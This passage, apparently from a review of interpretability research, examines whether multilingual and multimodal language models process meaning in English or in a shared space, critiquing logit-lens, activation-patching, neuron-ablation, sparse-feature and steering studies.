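It is less clear whether the early switch is a default. If every run had the same English default at layer 16, copying it from one run to another would change nothing. The patch does change the output, so the state in a run that will produce English must already differ from the state in a run that will produce, say, Chinese. In the patching results, a request for English takes effect at the last token several layers earlier than a request for most other languages. This is an advantage for English, but it is not the same as a tendency to write English when the prompt asks for something else. German, a Latin-script language with plenty of training data, behaved like English, and Qian and Scherrer describe the default as "English and high-resource Latin".

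The case for a default language therefore relies on a separate check with the logit lens. When Gemma 3 translated from English into Nynorsk, the probability of common English function words rose from 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% by layer 33. When it translated from English into Russian, the probability of Cyrillic letters stayed at or below 10% up to layer 23, then rose to 38% at layer 24 and 97% at layer 33. This is consistent with a model that favours English before it settles on Nynorsk. But the source sentences were English, so the English words could have come from the prompt, and the English peak came six layers after the switch in the patching experiment.

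### Do the answers depend on English?

The claim that models reason in English requires evidence that having English intermediate states affects the answer, not just that English is the default. In one suggestive example, Zhong and colleagues asked models, in Japanese, which month the school year starts in Japan. In Llama 2, the lens showed "nine" or "September", the usual start in the United States, before the correct answer, April, appeared in the later layers. In Swallow the wrong answer appeared at only one layer, and in LLM-jp it didn't appear. This could mean that Llama 2 first answers a question about American schools. It could also mean that September appeared much more often near words for the start of school in its training data, in which case the error comes from the associations the model learned, not the language it works in.

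The patching experiments of Dumas and colleagues suggest that multilingual models don't work in English. Replacing a word's hidden state with an average over several languages improved translation, which would be surprising if later layers needed the English version.

If a model does reason best in one language, disturbing its latent language should reduce its accuracy. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (Ozaki, Hiraoka et al., 2025) tested this on Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and LLM-jp-3. The models filled in the missing word in 2,000 translation items per language pair and 2,000 questions about geography and culture per language. Before the questions, the researchers inserted text about Japanese, Chinese or English-speaking culture, filling 20% to 100% of the maximum input length. They scored how consistently each model kept to one latent language through the second half of its layers by measuring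 how much the lens's prediction changed from layer to layer where the dominant language changed. A lower score means greater consistency.

The correlation between this score and accuracy should have been strongly negative. For LLM-jp-3, it ranged from −0.59 to −1.0 on some translation items, depending on the language of the inserted text. For Gemma 3 on English questions about culture, however, it was between 0.85 and 0.98, meaning that accuracy was higher when the latent language was less consistent. Ozaki and colleagues conclude that good performance doesn't always require a consistent latent language.

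The evidence is weak in both directions. Each correlation for the culture questions uses only five data points, one for each amount of inserted text. Gemma 3's consistency score on the English questions stayed between 0.02 and 0.03, while its accuracy fell from about 30% to between 12% and 23%. The long irrelevant text could have lowered accuracy for reasons unrelated to language. Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 also got almost none of the Japanese and Chinese questions right, so those correlations mean little.

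*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram, 2026) describes a larger experiment, which tested translation that models perform openly. Language models were given the same tasks in up to 41 languages and a set of tools, including one called Translate. The researchers recorded each model's written reasoning and tool calls but did not run the calls. On five of the six sets of tasks, the models chose Translate more often than any other tool. About 99% of the characters in the reasoning were plain ASCII (unaccented Latin letters, digits and punctuation), even when the task was in a script such as Devanagari, so the models mostly wrote out their reasoning in English.

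Mukherjee and colleagues then removed the Translate tool from four models, or required them to use it first on every task not in English. They measured how closely a model's sequence of actions in one language matched its sequence in another. Removing Translate seemed to raise agreement in all four models, but it also made the sequences shorter, and short sequences agree more by chance. The researchers therefore calculated the change in agreement with two different corrections for length. They also counted the task sets, out of six, on which both corrected estimates had the sign they predicted, which was a fall after removal and a rise after the requirement:

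| Model | Began with Translate before the change | Change when removed | Task sets as predicted | Change when required | Task sets as predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-M | 43% | +0.002, +0.006 | 1 | +0.011, +0.019 | 5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 70% | −0.043, −0.035 | 4 | +0.064, +0.067 | 5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81% | −0.051, +0.012 | 4 | +0.024, +0.015 | 3 |
| Qwen3 235B | 84% | −0.023, +0.066 | 4 | −0.011, −0.012 | 2 |

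They had predicted that requiring translation would help most where a model did not already translate, and they wrote this prediction into their analysis program before testing two of the four models. The number of task sets that improved followed the predicted order, but the size of the improvement did not. Gemma 3 gained several times more than Sarvam-M, even though Sarvam-M had more room to improve. Sarvam-M also followed the requirement to translate on only 81% of tasks, compared with about 99% for the others.

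The results for removing translation are less convincing. Agreement fell under both corrections only for Gemma 3. For Llama 4 and Qwen3, the two estimates have opposite signs, and Mukherjee and colleagues rely on the counts of task sets. They conclude that agreement falls in the three models that translate often but not in Sarvam-M, which translates least. The models also replaced Translate with other tools, such as Search or Summarize, so removing it may not have removed English.

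Two models were also told to reason in the language of the task. For tasks in non-Latin scripts, Gemma 3 wrote any of its reasoning in such a script on 0.79% of attempts, and Sarvam-M on 0.08%. This is strong evidence that the models default to writing in English and that a simple instruction doesn't change this, at least in this format, which labeled each step in English.

The experiment measured whether a model takes the same steps in different languages, not whether the steps are correct, so it is not evidence that the models need English to get the right answer. Across the models that followed the format, agreement between languages correlated with accuracy at only 0.38, and the relationship reversed in a quarter of the cases. Some of the gain in agreement from requiring translation may also be automatic, because two sequences that must begin with the same action agree on at least that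 action. The English in this experiment also appears in the text the models write, and a model could write its reasoning in English while its hidden states represent concepts that belong to no particular language.

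## Shared concepts and language-specific parts in multilingual models

A model that stores concepts in a language-independent form still has to read and write particular languages, such as Korean, so some of its parts must be language-specific. Researchers have tried to separate these parts from the shared ones by examining neurons, hidden states and sparse features. A common summary is that the first and last layers are language-specific and the middle layers are shared.

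### Neurons that serve one language

In 2024 several groups reported neurons that respond strongly to one language, mostly in the first and last few layers. Zhao and colleagues, for example, argued that models interpret a question in the first layers, reason in English in the middle layers and return to the question's language in the last layers. Tezuka and Inoue (2025) point out in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* that these studies located the neurons but left their function unclear.

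One way to find such neurons is to use activation statistics. Tezuka and Inoue label each sentence 1 if it is in the target language and 0 otherwise, then calculate a correlation ratio for each neuron. The ratio compares the difference in average activity between the two groups with the overall variation in activity. It is near 0 if the neuron's activity is unrelated to the language and 1 if the language completely determines the activity.

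The other way is to switch a neuron off and measure the damage. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, count a neuron N as related to a language if, for every sentence x in that language,

‖LLM(x) − LLM⊖N(x)‖ ≥ σ

Here LLM(x) is the model's output vector, LLM⊖N(x) is the output after setting the neuron's weights to zero, and σ is a threshold. They used 1,000 sentences in each of six languages (English, Chinese, Thai, Swahili, French and German). Switching off every neuron in turn would take too long, so they applied a faster parallel method. They define a neuron as a row or column of any weight matrix, while Tezuka and Inoue count only the units of the feed-forward networks, so the two papers' neuron counts are not comparable.

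In the 20 open models that Chen and colleagues tested, language-related neurons often made up less than 1% of the total. "Shared" neurons, those related to all six languages, made up roughly 0.3%, as did the "exclusive" neurons of a typical language. Switching off either group made the models much worse at predicting text, while switching off the same number of random neurons had almost no effect. The label "exclusive" is misleading because it covers every language-related neuron outside the shared set, so a neuron related to five of the six languages counts as exclusive to each of the five.

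Chen and colleagues also found that the ratio of shared to exclusive neurons rose from one generation of a model family to the next. Within groups of similarly sized models, the ratio's correlation with scores on multilingual tests of knowledge and mathematics averaged 0.92. But the groups are small (one consists of three successive 7-billion-weight Qwen models), and almost anything that improves steadily between releases would correlate with the ratio.

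To compare the importance of the two kinds of neuron, they divide the damage from switching off each group by the number of neurons in it:

importance = (ΔP(shared) / n(shared)) / (ΔP(exclusive) / n(exclusive))

ΔP is the rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. If switching off 1,000 shared neurons raises perplexity by 30 and switching off 1,000 exclusive neurons raises it by 10, the importance is 3. Importance also tended to rise in later generations, which Chen and colleagues interpret as a sign of emerging abstract thought. This interpretation goes well beyond the evidence, because a neuron that every language needs might represent meaning or might do basic work that any text requires, such as keeping the hidden state within its usual range.

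### Transfer neurons

Tezuka and Inoue propose that many language-specific neurons move hidden states between a region for one language and a region that all languages share. They studied Llama 3, Mistral and Aya Expanse, each with 32 layers. When they plotted Llama 3's hidden states for the same questions in five languages, the languages formed separate clusters in the first layers, came together towards the middle layers and separated again in the last ones. Dutch and Italian stayed close to English throughout, while Japanese and Korean never fully merged with the others.

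A feed-forward network's output is a sum in which each neuron i contributes a fixed vector v(i) multiplied by its activity a(i). A neuron can therefore push a hidden state in one direction. To score a neuron, Tezuka and Inoue take the state h just before the feed-forward network and measure how much closer the neuron's contribution alone would bring it to a target point C:

score(i) = average of [cos(h + a(i) v(i), C) − cos(h, C)]

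For example, if h is (3, 0), C lies in the direction (1, 1) and the neuron adds (0, 3), the cosine with C rises from 0.71 to 1 and the score is 0.29. For neurons that lead into the shared region, they searched layers 1 to 20 and set C to the average of the English and foreign-language states. For neurons that lead out of it, they searched layers 21 to 32 and set C to the average state of the foreign language. They kept the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons of each kind for each language, about 0.2% of the total. The inward neurons were mainly in the first and middle layers, and the outward ones mainly in the last.

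The inward neurons overlapped more between languages than the outward neurons did. The overlap was greatest between Dutch and Italian, where 75% of the neurons that were in either language's inward set were in both. The difference between inward and outward neurons makes sense if every language enters the same region but leaves it for a different one. It is also partly a product of the method, since the target for every inward set included the English states.

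Switching off the inward neurons greatly reduced the difference in similarity between translated and unrelated sentence pairs, which suggests that these neurons help to place sentences by meaning. The researchers then had Llama 3 answer factual questions with the inward neurons switched off, and again with 1,000 random neurons from the same layers switched off. They scored the answers by how many words they shared with the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, and considered only questions on which the intact model scored above 0.5:

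| | Japanese | Korean | Dutch | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation ratio, inward neurons | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Correlation ratio, outward neurons | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Score of intact model | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Change, inward neurons off | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.41 | −0.49 |
| Change, random neurons off | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.04 |

The inward neurons clearly matter for answering questions, but the performance losses from switching them off fit the hypothesis poorly. Dutch and Italian start closest to English, so they should lose the least, yet they lost far more than Japanese and Korean. The inward sets for Dutch and Italian may contain neurons that also have other functions in European languages, including English. Switching off the same neurons for English questions would test this.

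### Changing the concept and the language separately

A neuron is a small part of a model, and finding one that is shared across languages reveals little about what it represents. Dumas and colleagues instead studied whole hidden states. In one experiment, they used an averaged hidden state for "book" to change the concept that Llama 2 translated without changing the output language. In another, they changed the language but not the concept.

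One prompt asked the model to translate "book" from German into Italian, and another asked it to translate "lemon" from French into Chinese. The researchers copied the state at the last token of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time. When they copied it at layers 0 to 11, the model still wrote the Chinese word for "lemon". At layers 12 to 16, it wrote "limone", the Italian for "lemon", and from about layer 17 it wrote "libro", the Italian for "book". The output language therefore reached the last token at an earlier layer than the concept did.

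Qian and Scherrer later found the same order when Gemma 3 translated sentences. But the order probably depends on the task, because Dumas and colleagues note that a parallel study of factual questions found the reverse.

They considered two explanations for their results. In the first, a word's hidden state is the sum of a concept part and a language part, as in Schut and colleagues' experiment with mixtures of Dutch and English states, so averaging over languages keeps the concept. In the second, the state for a French word fuses its meaning with French, so the model needs a separate procedure for translating from each language to every other. Ten languages would require 90 procedures, compared with ten if each output language needs only one procedure for expressing concepts. Averaging over languages should interfere with these separate translation procedures, but it improved results in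 Llama 2 and the other models they tested, including Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen 1.5 and Aya 23. Averaging over different prompts with the same pair of languages gave no such improvement, so the gain did not come just from averaging out noise between prompts.

An averaged state also worked outside translation. The researchers inserted it into a prompt that asked for a dictionary definition of a different word, and the model defined the inserted concept about as well as it did when asked directly, or better. This is good evidence of interchangeability for common nouns. However, most of the concepts were things one could draw, and the researchers did not test words such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit" (the feeling of being alone in the woods), which have no ready equivalent in other languages.

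### When shared concepts appear in training

A model might learn separate concepts for each language first and merge them later. In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) tested for this by repeating the averaging experiment on 26 versions of EuroLLM saved during training. EuroLLM has 1.7 billion weights and was trained mainly on European languages. They used 398 nouns, including abstract ones, and counted a translation as correct only if the whole word matched.

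For example, to make the model produce "mill" in a prompt that translated "skirt" from French into English, they averaged states for "mill" over 42 language pairs that included neither French nor English. They compared the result with the model's ordinary translation of "mill" and with a patch from a prompt that copied the English word. If the model began with a separate English code, the English patch should have been much better early on, especially for English output. It did lead early on for English output, but the multilingual average was not far behind. For Chinese and Russian output, the average was at least as good as the English patch throughout.

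Patching with the average also matched or beat ordinary translation for most language pairs from early in training. Körner and colleagues conclude that shared concepts emerge early, with no clear language-specific stage beforehand, and that training then refines them. The gains were largest for English output, smaller for Chinese and smallest for Russian, in line with each language's share of the training data. Patching was less reliable for rare words.

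After having native speakers read the translations, the researchers attributed some of the improvement to the patch removing ambiguity from the question, not to better translation. The French "avocat" can mean "lawyer" or "avocado". Without patching, the model translated it as "avocado", but with patching it gave the expected answer, "attorney". An average over many languages contains little of the avocado meaning, because few of those languages use the same word for both. Patching also stopped the model from copying words that look English, so it translated the French "tour" as "tower" instead of "tour". Some of the improvement that Dumas and colleagues found may have the same cause. Even so, the patch could not work unless the languages had compatible codes.

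Most translations in EuroLLM's training data involved English until the last tenth of training, when the model received translations between many pairs of languages. Translation then improved, particularly for languages with little data, and the patched outputs more often matched the expected word exactly. Körner and colleagues suggest that the new translations aligned these languages with the shared concepts. The last tenth of training also used much more high-quality text and less web text, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

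### The opposite of "small"

Sparse features let researchers follow a concept through several steps. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced circuits in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to Anthropic, when the model was asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, it used the same core features for smallness and oppositeness in each language. Together these features activated a concept of largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question.

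The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. This agrees with the rise in shared neurons that Chen and colleagues found between model generations, but it does not establish whether size itself causes the increase in sharing.

Overlap is the number of features active in both languages divided by the number active in either. If an English sentence and its French translation each activate 60 features and share 40 of them, the overlap is 40/80, or 0.5. Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, later noticed that the overlap between translations rises with the length of the text. The model may build a fuller and more shared representation as it processes more text, or irrelevant features, such as those that track position in the text, may inflate the score.

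Jermyn and Gurnee tested whether the shared representation takes time to develop by comparing the first and last sentences of paired English and French paragraphs. Last sentences overlapped more than first ones, although they are not longer on average. In unrelated paragraphs, last sentences overlapped less than first ones. Irrelevant features should have affected related and unrelated text in the same way, so the results favour the idea of gradual development. Jermyn and Gurnee present this as an informal laboratory note, without a full analysis. If the idea is right, experiments on single words and short sentences may underestimate how much languages share.

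### Five languages in different proportions

Outsiders cannot control the language mixtures used to train commercial models, so Harrasse and colleagues trained nine of their own on mixtures of English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They trained four models with 12 layers and about 178 million weights on web text that was 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% English, with the rest divided equally among the other languages. Four smaller models with 4 layers learned from translated children's stories in the same proportions. The ninth model, with 12 layers, learned from equal amounts of the four languages other than English. All nine used a tokenizer built from equal amounts of the five languages.

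The researchers trained cross-layer transcoders on these models and averaged the multilingual scores of each layer's features, giving more weight to those active more often. In the 12-layer models, the score was low in the first layers, rose sharply in the middle and fell towards the end, whatever the proportion of English. The model without English had the same curve, with its peak at layers 5 and 6. Llama 3.2 1B, an existing model from Meta, showed broadly the same rise.

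This is strong evidence that a multilingual middle region does not require English. Harrasse and colleagues call such a region a fundamental property of the architecture, but their results do not establish that. All the larger models learned from the same kinds of web text, which may contain names, numbers and quotations that link languages. In experiments by Doshi and colleagues with two artificial languages, whether the languages shared coordinates depended on whether some sentences mixed them.

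Attribution graphs for individual prompts showed a similar pattern. For "Winter, spring, summer, and autumn are the four", the middle layers contained groups of features that were active in all five languages. The last layers contained features that are active on a large share of one language's tokens, sometimes more than half, and influence which language the model writes. Setting one language's late features to zero and adding another's, with activities taken from a translated prompt, moved the word in the new language much higher in the model's ranking. Making it the top prediction usually required changing more features or searching for the right intervention strength.

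Languages that dominated the training data had fewer of these late features, which is consistent with English being a default that needs less explicit marking. Harrasse and colleagues report that 77% to 84% of the features specific to other languages are also specific to English, but this is incompatible with their definition, which counts a feature as specific to a language only if at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language. A feature could qualify for two languages only if its sequences were split exactly in half between them.

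### Determiners, split words and shallow models

The middle layers are less uniformly shared than the average curve suggests. When the next word was a preposition, as after "It was a piece" or the French "J'ai bu une tasse" ("I drank a cup"), the models relied mainly on language-specific features. Harrasse and colleagues found the same for determiners such as "the". This matches Schut and colleagues' finding that such words seldom have an English equivalent in the intermediate layers. The likely reason is that the choice of a preposition or determiner depends on each language's grammar. Other researchers have found shared features for grammatical concepts, so not all grammar is language-specific.

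The first layers are not always language-specific either. When the tokenizer kept words whole, the first layer sometimes already linked words with the same meaning across languages. The low scores for early layers are also partly due to how Harrasse and colleagues measured them, using the 100 text sequences that activate each feature most strongly. The early scores were higher in a larger sample, because many early features respond mainly to one token but also weakly to unrelated tokens in other languages.

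In the four-layer models, every layer had a similar score, with no rise and fall. Harrasse and colleagues infer that a model needs a minimum depth to develop separate stages. This is plausible, since a few layers leave little room to convert into and out of a shared form. But these models were also smaller and were trained on simple stories, so depth may not be the only cause.

### Why other languages do worse

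Languages can share middle layers and still differ in performance. Even the model trained on equal amounts of each language did better in English. Harrasse and colleagues attribute this partly to the way the tokenizer splits words. Arabic words took an average of 1.97 tokens and English words 1.53, and 89% of the Arabic tokens were fragments without meaning, compared with 58% of the English ones. The Arabic word for "radar", for instance, became three pieces, "al-r", "ad" and "ar". The layers up to layer 3 had to reassemble words before the model could process their meaning. Languages with more splitting also had weaker connections from the token embeddings to the features that produce the answer (correlation −0.82).

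Weak features in the middle layers were a second cause. When asked for the opposite of "men" in Arabic, the model trained on 90% English did not activate a group of features for men and women that was active in most of the other languages. The group did appear in the model trained on 50% English. In the failing cases, features that copied "men" from the question seemed to compete with features that led to "women". Weakening the copying features and strengthening the others produced the right answer in every failing example. However, the researchers assembled the groups by hand and tried many strengths until one worked. The result shows that the model can use the features, but it is weaker evidence that their absence caused the errors.

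To find a third cause, they trained the models further on Arabic, Chinese or German and compared the sparse features before and after. The largest changes were in the last layers, where features that raise the probability of words in the target language became stronger. This suggests that some of the original weakness came from difficulty turning shared concepts back into words. The extra training also helped the early layers reassemble split words in Arabic and German, but it had the opposite effect in Chinese. Harrasse and colleagues suspect that the model relies more on memorised patterns for Chinese.

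## The semantic hub hypothesis

Multilingual models seem to represent many languages in a partly shared form in their middle layers. Wu and colleagues extend this idea to every kind of input a language model accepts. According to their semantic hub hypothesis, the early layers map text, arithmetic, code, images and audio into a shared representation space, the middle layers process them there, and the last layers convert the result into the required output. The name comes from a neuroscientific theory in which one brain region integrates information from different senses. The alternative is that a model keeps a separate subspace for each kind of input.

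### Two conditions

Let x be an input, y an input of another kind with the same meaning, and u an unrelated input of the same kind as y. For example, x could be an English sentence, y its Chinese translation and u some other Chinese sentence. If h(x) is the hidden state at the last token of x in a middle layer, the first condition is

cos(h(x), h(y)) > cos(h(x), h(u))

The second condition applies to models that learned mainly from one language, such as Llama 2. After the Chinese for "This paper is so hard to", the hidden state of such a model should be closer to the English word "write" than to the Chinese word for it, even though the Chinese word has to come next. If e(w) is the unembedding vector of the word w, this means

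h(x) · e("write") > h(x) · e(Chinese word for "write")

Apart from normalisation, both sides are logit-lens scores, so the condition holds if the lens gives the English word the higher probability.

The first condition can hold even when two modalities lie in separate regions. The photos and captions of a dog and a car in the earlier example lie in separate regions, but the dog photo has a cosine of −0.28 with its own caption and −0.64 with the car caption, which satisfies the condition. The condition does rule out subspaces at right angles to each other, because every cosine between them would be zero.

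### English and Chinese text

Wu and colleagues tested the first condition on the 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences mentioned earlier. They added "This represents", or the Chinese equivalent, to the end of each sentence, because models trained mainly on English tend to switch back to English after a complete Chinese sentence. They used versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Baichuan-2 and BLOOM with 7 or 8 billion weights. The cosine between translations sometimes rose above 0.8, but unrelated sentences also had fairly high cosines. Translations had higher cosines than unrelated sentences by at most about 0.25, mostly in the middle layers.

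For the second condition, they gave Llama 3 the beginnings of 1,000 Chinese Wikipedia sentences and compared the lens's probabilities for the next Chinese word and its English translation. In the early layers, neither word was more probable than chance. From layer 17 until layer 31 of 32, the English word was clearly more probable than the Chinese one.

This test covers only a small selection of words, because the next token had to be a complete Chinese word with a dictionary translation that is a single English token. Of the six tokens in the Chinese for "Today is a happy day", only "today" met these requirements. Llama 3 might process less common words, or words that it splits into several tokens, differently.

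A broader test used 10,000 English and Chinese Wikipedia sentences. The researchers used a large multilingual web collection to estimate how strongly each vocabulary token indicates each language, then combined these estimates with the lens's probabilities. When the input was Chinese, English was more probable in the middle layers of Llama 2 and Llama 3, and Chinese became more probable only in the last layers. The pattern was reversed in Baichuan-2, which was trained mostly on Chinese, with Chinese more probable in the middle layers when the input was English. The 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 gave similar results to the smaller ones.

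BLOOM, with its more balanced training mixture, had no clear intermediate language, and the tokens nearest to its hidden states were mostly symbols with no obvious meaning. It still met the first condition, so a model can bring translations together without placing them near the words of any one language. The transcoder experiments on models without a dominant language also suggest this.

### Sums, code and sentence structure

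The evidence from arithmetic is weaker. Wu and colleagues compared 1,123 sums and products in numerals, such as "5+3", with the same expressions in English words, such as "five plus three". Exact translations had similar hidden states, but the embeddings of "3" and "three" are already close, so this could reflect the individual tokens. Expressions with the same value but different numbers, such as "5+3" and "two plus six", also had more similar hidden states than expressions with different values. However, they tend to contain numbers of similar size, which could explain some of this.

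The advantage for exact translations was largest in the early to middle layers and then fell to nearly zero. Some decline fits the hypothesis, because the last layers have to prepare different outputs. But an early peak would also be expected if the similarity came from the embeddings. The second condition did not clearly hold either. The lens gave the numeral and the English number word similar probabilities until about layer 25, when the numeral became more probable.

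Wu and colleagues tested Llama 2 on code using MBPP, a collection of 974 short Python programs. At 6,923 commas inside lists such as "[1.0, 2.0,", the lens gave the English word "and" a higher probability in the middle layers than the token that came next. "And" also scored higher than "or" and "not", but those words are less common, so the comparison does not rule out that the lens generally favors frequent tokens. A stricter test would measure the probability of "and" at other places in the programs.

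Another test used 540 arguments taken from function calls. Python's "range" function, for instance, takes arguments called "start" and "end", which a programmer replaces with values. Llama 2's hidden states before an argument, in the early to middle layers, were usually closer to the argument's name than to the value that followed. The name usually appeared nowhere in the preceding code, so Llama 2 seems to have represented the argument's role before its value.

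Wu and colleagues' best-controlled test of the first condition used English sentences and formal descriptions of their meaning. For "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake", the description labels Eleanor as the agent, Evelyn as the recipient and the cake as the thing sold. The researchers compared each of 2,233 sentences containing two names with its correct description and with one that swapped the names. Both descriptions contain the same words, but the sentences were closer to the correct ones. The result held when the researchers also shuffled the order of the parts of the description. But BLOOM did little better than chance, and the researchers suggest that weaker models may not organise meaning in this way.

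They also used the lens to look for the words "agent", "recipient" and "theme" before names that play these roles. Llama 3 almost always gave "agent" the highest probability, whichever role was correct. The correct role ranked highest only after they subtracted each role word's average probability. Llama 2 did not show this pattern.

### Images and sound

Most image and audio models have no vocabulary tokens for patches or sounds, so Wu and colleagues could not test the second condition on them. They used an easier test instead, in which the lens must give a matching English word a higher probability than an unrelated one.

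The image tests used LLaVA and Chameleon, a model trained on images and text together. The 1,000 photographs from MSCOCO were represented closer to their own captions than to unrelated ones, but the difference in cosine similarity was at most about 0.04, far smaller than for translations. When LLaVA processed plain red, green, blue or black images, the nearest vocabulary token was the right color word for just over 20% of patches at the best layers. In LLaVA, patches of photographs also matched the names of the objects they showed much better than random names. In Chameleon this was true at only one layer, and the difference was not statistically significant.

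The researchers tested sound with SALMONN, using 1,000 ten-second clips with labels such as "duck quacking". The right label was closer to the clip than other labels were, by at most about 0.05. The lens also gave higher probability to words from the right label than to words from a random one, but the average for the right label's words was at most about 0.0002.

LLaVA and SALMONN build on language models already trained on text, so the simplest solution in training may be to convert pictures and sounds into states that the language model can already use. The "hub" in these models could then be a text space that other inputs are mapped into, rather than a neutral region shared by all modalities. Chameleon is a better test of a neutral hub, and its similarity results were weaker.

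### Steering with English words

Wu and colleagues also altered hidden states with vectors derived from English, to check whether the models use what the states share. To change the sentiment of Spanish and Chinese text, they took the difference between the states for "Good" and "Bad" at layer 17 and added it while the model continued 1,000 texts in each language. They compared this with the corresponding vectors from the text's own language. A classifier scored the results, and higher scores mean more positive text. These are the averages that Wu and colleagues report over ten runs:

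| Model and text | No steering | Negative, own language | Negative, English | Positive, own language | Positive, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Spanish | 0.143 | 0.125 | 0.139 | 0.175 | 0.159 |
| Llama 3, Chinese | 0.178 | 0.152 | 0.161 | 0.153 | 0.179 |
| Llama 2, Spanish | 0.144 | 0.143 | 0.097 | 0.164 | 0.149 |
| Llama 2, Chinese | 0.223 | 0.117 | 0.156 | 0.359 | 0.227 |

The researchers describe cross-lingual steering as consistently successful, but their results only partly support this. In Llama 3, all four results for English steering were within one standard deviation of the unsteered result. In Llama 2, English steering made the text more negative but hardly ever more positive. The largest effect in their table, Chinese steering of Chinese text in Llama 2, came with a breakdown in fluency. Schut and colleagues' topic experiments are better evidence that English directions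 can control text in other languages.

The other interventions had larger effects:

- **Arithmetic.** In expressions such as "4=1+3", they altered the state at the plus sign so that the model would write "2" instead of "3". They counted a success only if the model then added "+1" to make the sum correct, and this happened in over 90% of 846 cases at the best strength.
- **Code.** They added the difference between the unembedding vectors of "start" and "end" to Llama 2's state at the opening bracket of 159 calls of the form "range(end)". At best, 67% became "range(0, end)".
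- **Images.** They showed Chameleon two colours and replaced the states for one of them with the vector for a third colour's name minus the vector for the original colour's name. In more than 80% of 48 cases at the best layer, the model named both the new colour and the untouched one.
- **Sound.** They played 1,000 animal sounds to SALMONN and asked whether the animal was a mammal, while steering towards the name of a different animal. The answers moved in the intended direction, but the average probability of "yes" stayed between about 0.55 and 0.75 whichever way they steered.

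Once the model has written "4=1+2", "+1" is the obvious way to continue, so the added "+1" gives little support to Wu and colleagues' view that they had changed the model's reasoning. The experiment does show that English number words can change which numeral the model writes. But the intervention was at layer 25 in Llama 3 and layer 30 in Llama 2, where numerals and English words no longer had especially similar states, so it is weak evidence for a shared middle region.

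The colour experiment has a useful control, since a simple bias towards the new word would have affected both colours. The experiment shows that Chameleon can use an English word's vector in place of an image patch, a form of interchangeability, but not that image patches normally produce such vectors. The researchers could not test harder questions, such as which country's flag has the two colours, because Chameleon failed them even without an intervention. None of the experiments compared English vectors with random vectors of the same size.

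### Which parts of the states match?

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran such a control for sound in *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*. They studied Qwen2.5-Omni, Audio Flamingo 3 and DeSTA2.5-Audio, all built on language models, using recordings of animals and of speech that varied in emotion, language and speaker's gender. For each label, such as "angry", they compared the neurons' average activity on recordings with their average activity on written descriptions such as "The speaker feels angry".

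Lin and colleagues then found that whether the labels matched accounted for under 2% of the variation in cosine similarity for emotion, gender and language in every model, and at most 9.7% for animals. Most of the variation came from labels that were similar to everything. The small advantages that Wu and colleagues found for sound fit this result, although they compared hidden states one layer at a time, while Lin and colleagues combined neuron activity from all layers.

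The result was clearer for individual neurons. For each label, Lin and colleagues listed the neurons whose activity was most specific to it, once for recordings and once for text. The recording and text lists had more neurons in common when their labels matched, and the proportion of variation due to matching rose to between 9% and 92%. This suggests that sound and text share a limited set of neurons, while most of the representation differs for reasons unrelated to the label.

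To test whether the models use the shared neurons, the researchers shifted them in a direction calculated only from text while the model processed a recording with a different label. They compared the effect with that of shifting five random sets of neurons. The target answer became significantly more common for 18 of the 24 labels in Qwen2.5-Omni, 17 in Audio Flamingo 3 and 7 in DeSTA2.5-Audio. With silent input, shifting the shared neurons could make Qwen2.5-Omni answer "happy" every time, compared with 20% of the time without any shift and 45% with the best random set.

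DeSTA2.5-Audio had weaker results, although one might expect it to depend most on text representations because its developers kept the language model fixed and trained only the part that feeds sound into it. Lin and colleagues suggest that the results were weaker because the model also receives a written transcript of any speech, which steering does not change.

### More than one anchor language

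Later work supports the first condition better than the second. Tezuka and Inoue found that neighbour overlap between English and four other languages peaked in the middle layers of Llama 3 and Aya Expanse. They interpret this as sentences with the same meaning moving to similar places, but neighbour overlap measures whether the languages' geometries match, not whether their sentences are in the same place. Nielsen et al. (2025) also warn that comparing language models' states by cosine or Euclidean distance often produces nuisance hubs, like "chien" in the toy retrieval test. These hubs could distort neighbour counts, but they probably have less effect on Wu and colleagues' averages over thousands of pairs.

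The second condition depends on the logit lens. Bayazit and colleagues found that this method shows more English than other probes on the same hidden states. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026) uses two further methods to study speech models. It compares the hidden state at each speech token with the model's average state for each written word, and it trains simple classifiers to identify the current and next words. Both methods can detect information that the unembedding misses.

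Some models appear to have more than one anchor language. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the logit lens to Qwen3-Omni at the audio input positions. For 948 clips with English prompts, the top words in the middle layers were English 52.6% of the time and Chinese 38.5%. The Chinese word for "music" was the top word somewhere in 30% of music clips but only 6% of other clips, so a general bias towards Chinese tokens can't explain the result. Qwen's developer, Alibaba, is a Chinese company, and the model's training data probably contain a great deal of both languages.

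Fan and colleagues also replaced the real recording with silence or a different clip while keeping the written question and answer options identical. The sound had no effect on the lens's reading at the input, but its effect became significant about 12% of the way through the layers. Copying the middle-layer states from a run with the real sound into a run without it affected the answer, which is evidence that the model uses those states. However, the lens is noisy, and the researchers describe their account as qualitative.

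*The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) reports that correct answers often appear in intermediate layers in a language other than the target language. The mix of intermediate languages was about the same regardless of the target language, which is consistent with a shared processing stage, though not necessarily one in English.

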